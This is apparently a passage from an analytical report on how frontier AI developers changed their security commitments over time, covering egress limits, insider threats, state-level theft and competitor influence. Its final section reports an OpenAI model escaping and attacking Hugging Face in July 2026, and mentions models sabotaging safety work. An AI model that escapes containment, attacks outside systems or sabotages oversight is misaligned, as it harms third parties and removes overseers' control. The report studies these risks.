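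The company put much of its effort into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how quickly data can leave its systems. Under a cap of one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need more than eleven days to remove a terabyte of weights, but less than four hours to remove as many documents as Ding took.

Karnofsky thought the controls were a reasonable investment but worried that they had drawn attention away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks. He thought the company may have concentrated on what its policy measured.

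Karnofsky's account also helps explain the insider exclusion. Some people at Anthropic believed ASL-3 should stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others thought the company was aiming lower. He called the first goal unrealistic in the time available, and thought Anthropic probably met the second even without the egress controls. Anthropic chose the second, easier goal in version 2.2.

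That explanation is less flattering than the reasons in the change log, which concern only the size of the risk. Both may be true, since a company can sincerely conclude that a measure adds little safety while also knowing that it cannot finish the measure before its next model comes out. But Anthropic needed to meet ASL-3 that same month, which makes the official explanation harder to accept on its own.

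### Why protection against states became a recommendation

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy required protection against theft by states once a model could dramatically speed up AI development. In March 2025, Anthropic had specified this as the minimum and expected that it might need more. In version 3.0 of the policy, it moved this level of protection into its recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. It argued that if one developer stops to build strong security and the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

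According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then, except by pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company's models so much that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either unilaterally, because some competitors close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity.

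He also thought the old commitment was making the company's risk assessments worse. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would force a slowdown that could badly damage the business. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments under this pressure, but he wanted to remove it.

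Critics mostly accepted that competition was a real problem but disagreed about the remedy. GovAI concluded that Anthropic had weakened its future security commitments but kept its existing protections. It preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow, but thought Anthropic could still have promised more on its own, such as a minimum amount of staff or money for its safety goals. It also worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to lower their commitments without becoming more open in return.

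Another objection was that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the old policy. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky had anticipated this kind of criticism, writing that the policy had always allowed for revisions but that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding.

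Since 2024, an exception in the old policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In 2026 it rewrote the policy instead of using the exception. Karnofsky feared that using the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could drop commitments that became inconvenient.

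Anthropic had similarly left protection against insiders for its higher security levels, which version 3.0 no longer contains. For AI that can replace large research teams, the company now recommends that the whole industry guard against malicious employees with the highest access, including a company's chief executive. Its own plan is narrower than this recommendation. It intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and models.

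Anthropic still recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4 for such models, and it did not argue that state theft had become less likely or less harmful. It judged that promising that level of security unilaterally was too great a burden, and the breaches and warnings of earlier years did not change that judgment. Rising capabilities also contributed to the revision. Anthropic made the commitment when the models that would trigger it seemed far away, and dropped it as they came closer.

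### Following competitors up and down

Developers also change their frameworks because other developers have changed theirs. Anthropic says it hoped to start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind almost eight.

There is direct evidence that AI companies paid attention to each other. Google's September 2025 framework refers readers to the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic has said that talking with other companies through the forum helped it decide which capabilities to prioritise. The similarities between the policies METR compared do not prove that companies copied one another, since they had also read the same RAND report and signed the same government commitments.

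Tying security to what competitors do can lower it as well as raise it. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, Google can accept a dangerous model's security if it reaches the recommended level, or if it at least matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer used the second test, they could all stay below the recommended level, each citing the others' security as justification. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

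Competitors can also prompt Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. If one introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to do so. But it does not promise to delay a model until it has caught up.

The companies' arguments resemble each other as well. In February 2025, Google DeepMind called security a "collective-action problem", because one developer's precautions are much less useful if the others do not take them. Anthropic used the same reasoning a year later to withdraw its commitment on states. The argument is plausible and any company could have reached it independently, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of influence. When they explained these decisions, the companies were thinking more about their competitors' future behaviour than about past thefts.

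### Commercial secrets and OpenAI's restrictions in 2025

A developer has good business reasons to protect its weights and methods even if it expects no catastrophe. In May 2024, about 8% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related areas, and the company expected that share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. Five months later, it estimated that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5–10% of its staff, about the same share as in May.

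Anthropic's planned ASL-3 controls also covered algorithmic secrets, meaning training techniques and other valuable intellectual property. In July 2026 it went a little further. Its policy had required it to share complete risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance, and it reduced this to at least 200 employees because some information was so sensitive that it needed "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grew. Ding's case also supports this change, but the company's growth is enough to explain it.

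The clearest example of commercial pressure comes from OpenAI. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had sped up an existing security campaign after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of using distillation to copy its models. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had:

- limited which employees could see sensitive algorithms and new products
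- moved some of its technology onto computers with no outside connection
- blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them
- introduced fingerprint scans for parts of its offices
- strengthened physical security at its data centres and hired more security staff

Much of this work was under way before DeepSeek released its model, so DeepSeek cannot have been the original reason for all of it. The newspaper reported, for example, that only approved staff could discuss the model o1 in shared office space while OpenAI was developing it. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek's model. It had also described limits on outgoing connections from its research computers in June 2024. DeepSeek's success may still have made the work more urgent, as the newspaper reported.

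The measures also do little against distillation, which a customer can attempt without access to OpenAI's offices or files. Limits on use and checks on customers would address it more directly. Restricting who can see algorithms is a better defence against spies and disloyal employees than against distillation.

The new restrictions would have reduced the damage from the 2023 breach, in which a hacker read staff discussions about the design of OpenAI's technology. They therefore address that failure more directly than any step OpenAI announced in 2023 or 2024. But the newspaper reported them more than two years after the breach and named a different trigger. A company worried about a fast-moving competitor would want the same restrictions, so the link to the breach is weak.

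OpenAI revised its published framework in the same period but did not present the changes as a response to DeepSeek. The restrictions the newspaper reported were part of OpenAI's ordinary corporate security, which it can change without revising a framework. Without the report, outsiders would have known little about one of the most extensive security changes at any of these companies.

Anthropic, by contrast, dropped protection against distillation from ASL-2 in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek's model appeared, and recorded no change to that decision in its next two revisions, in March and May 2025. It had dropped the requirement because its models were not yet dangerous, and a dispute over commercial copying did not affect that reason.

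### When the model is the attacker

In the earlier incidents, a person had taken something from an AI company, but in July 2026 an OpenAI model got out and attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Encrypting the weights or screening employees would not prevent such an attack. A developer has to limit what the model can reach, watch what it does and stop it quickly.

Some protections work against both threats. Limits on outgoing data make it harder for a thief to remove the weights and for a model to copy itself elsewhere. But a model can attack another company over an ordinary network connection without moving its weights, and such an attack may involve very little data.

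Anthropic's first policy had dealt with part of this problem. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the 2023 text was about "containment", which included the risk that a model might escape on its own, although this hardly applied at ASL-3. The 2024 version covered only security against people. In 2026, Anthropic recommended that developers monitor and restrict what models do inside their companies, mainly because a model might sabotage safety work or the training of later models.

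The attack on Hugging Face has not led to a new version of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still current on 13 November, and none of its five changes concerns models that break out. Anthropic's lack of a revision is weaker evidence than OpenAI's would be, because OpenAI's model carried out the attack.

OpenAI's May 2026 framework already restricted what its models could send out. It is unclear whether the company has revised the framework because of the attack. If it makes an important change, its rules now require it to publish the reasons.
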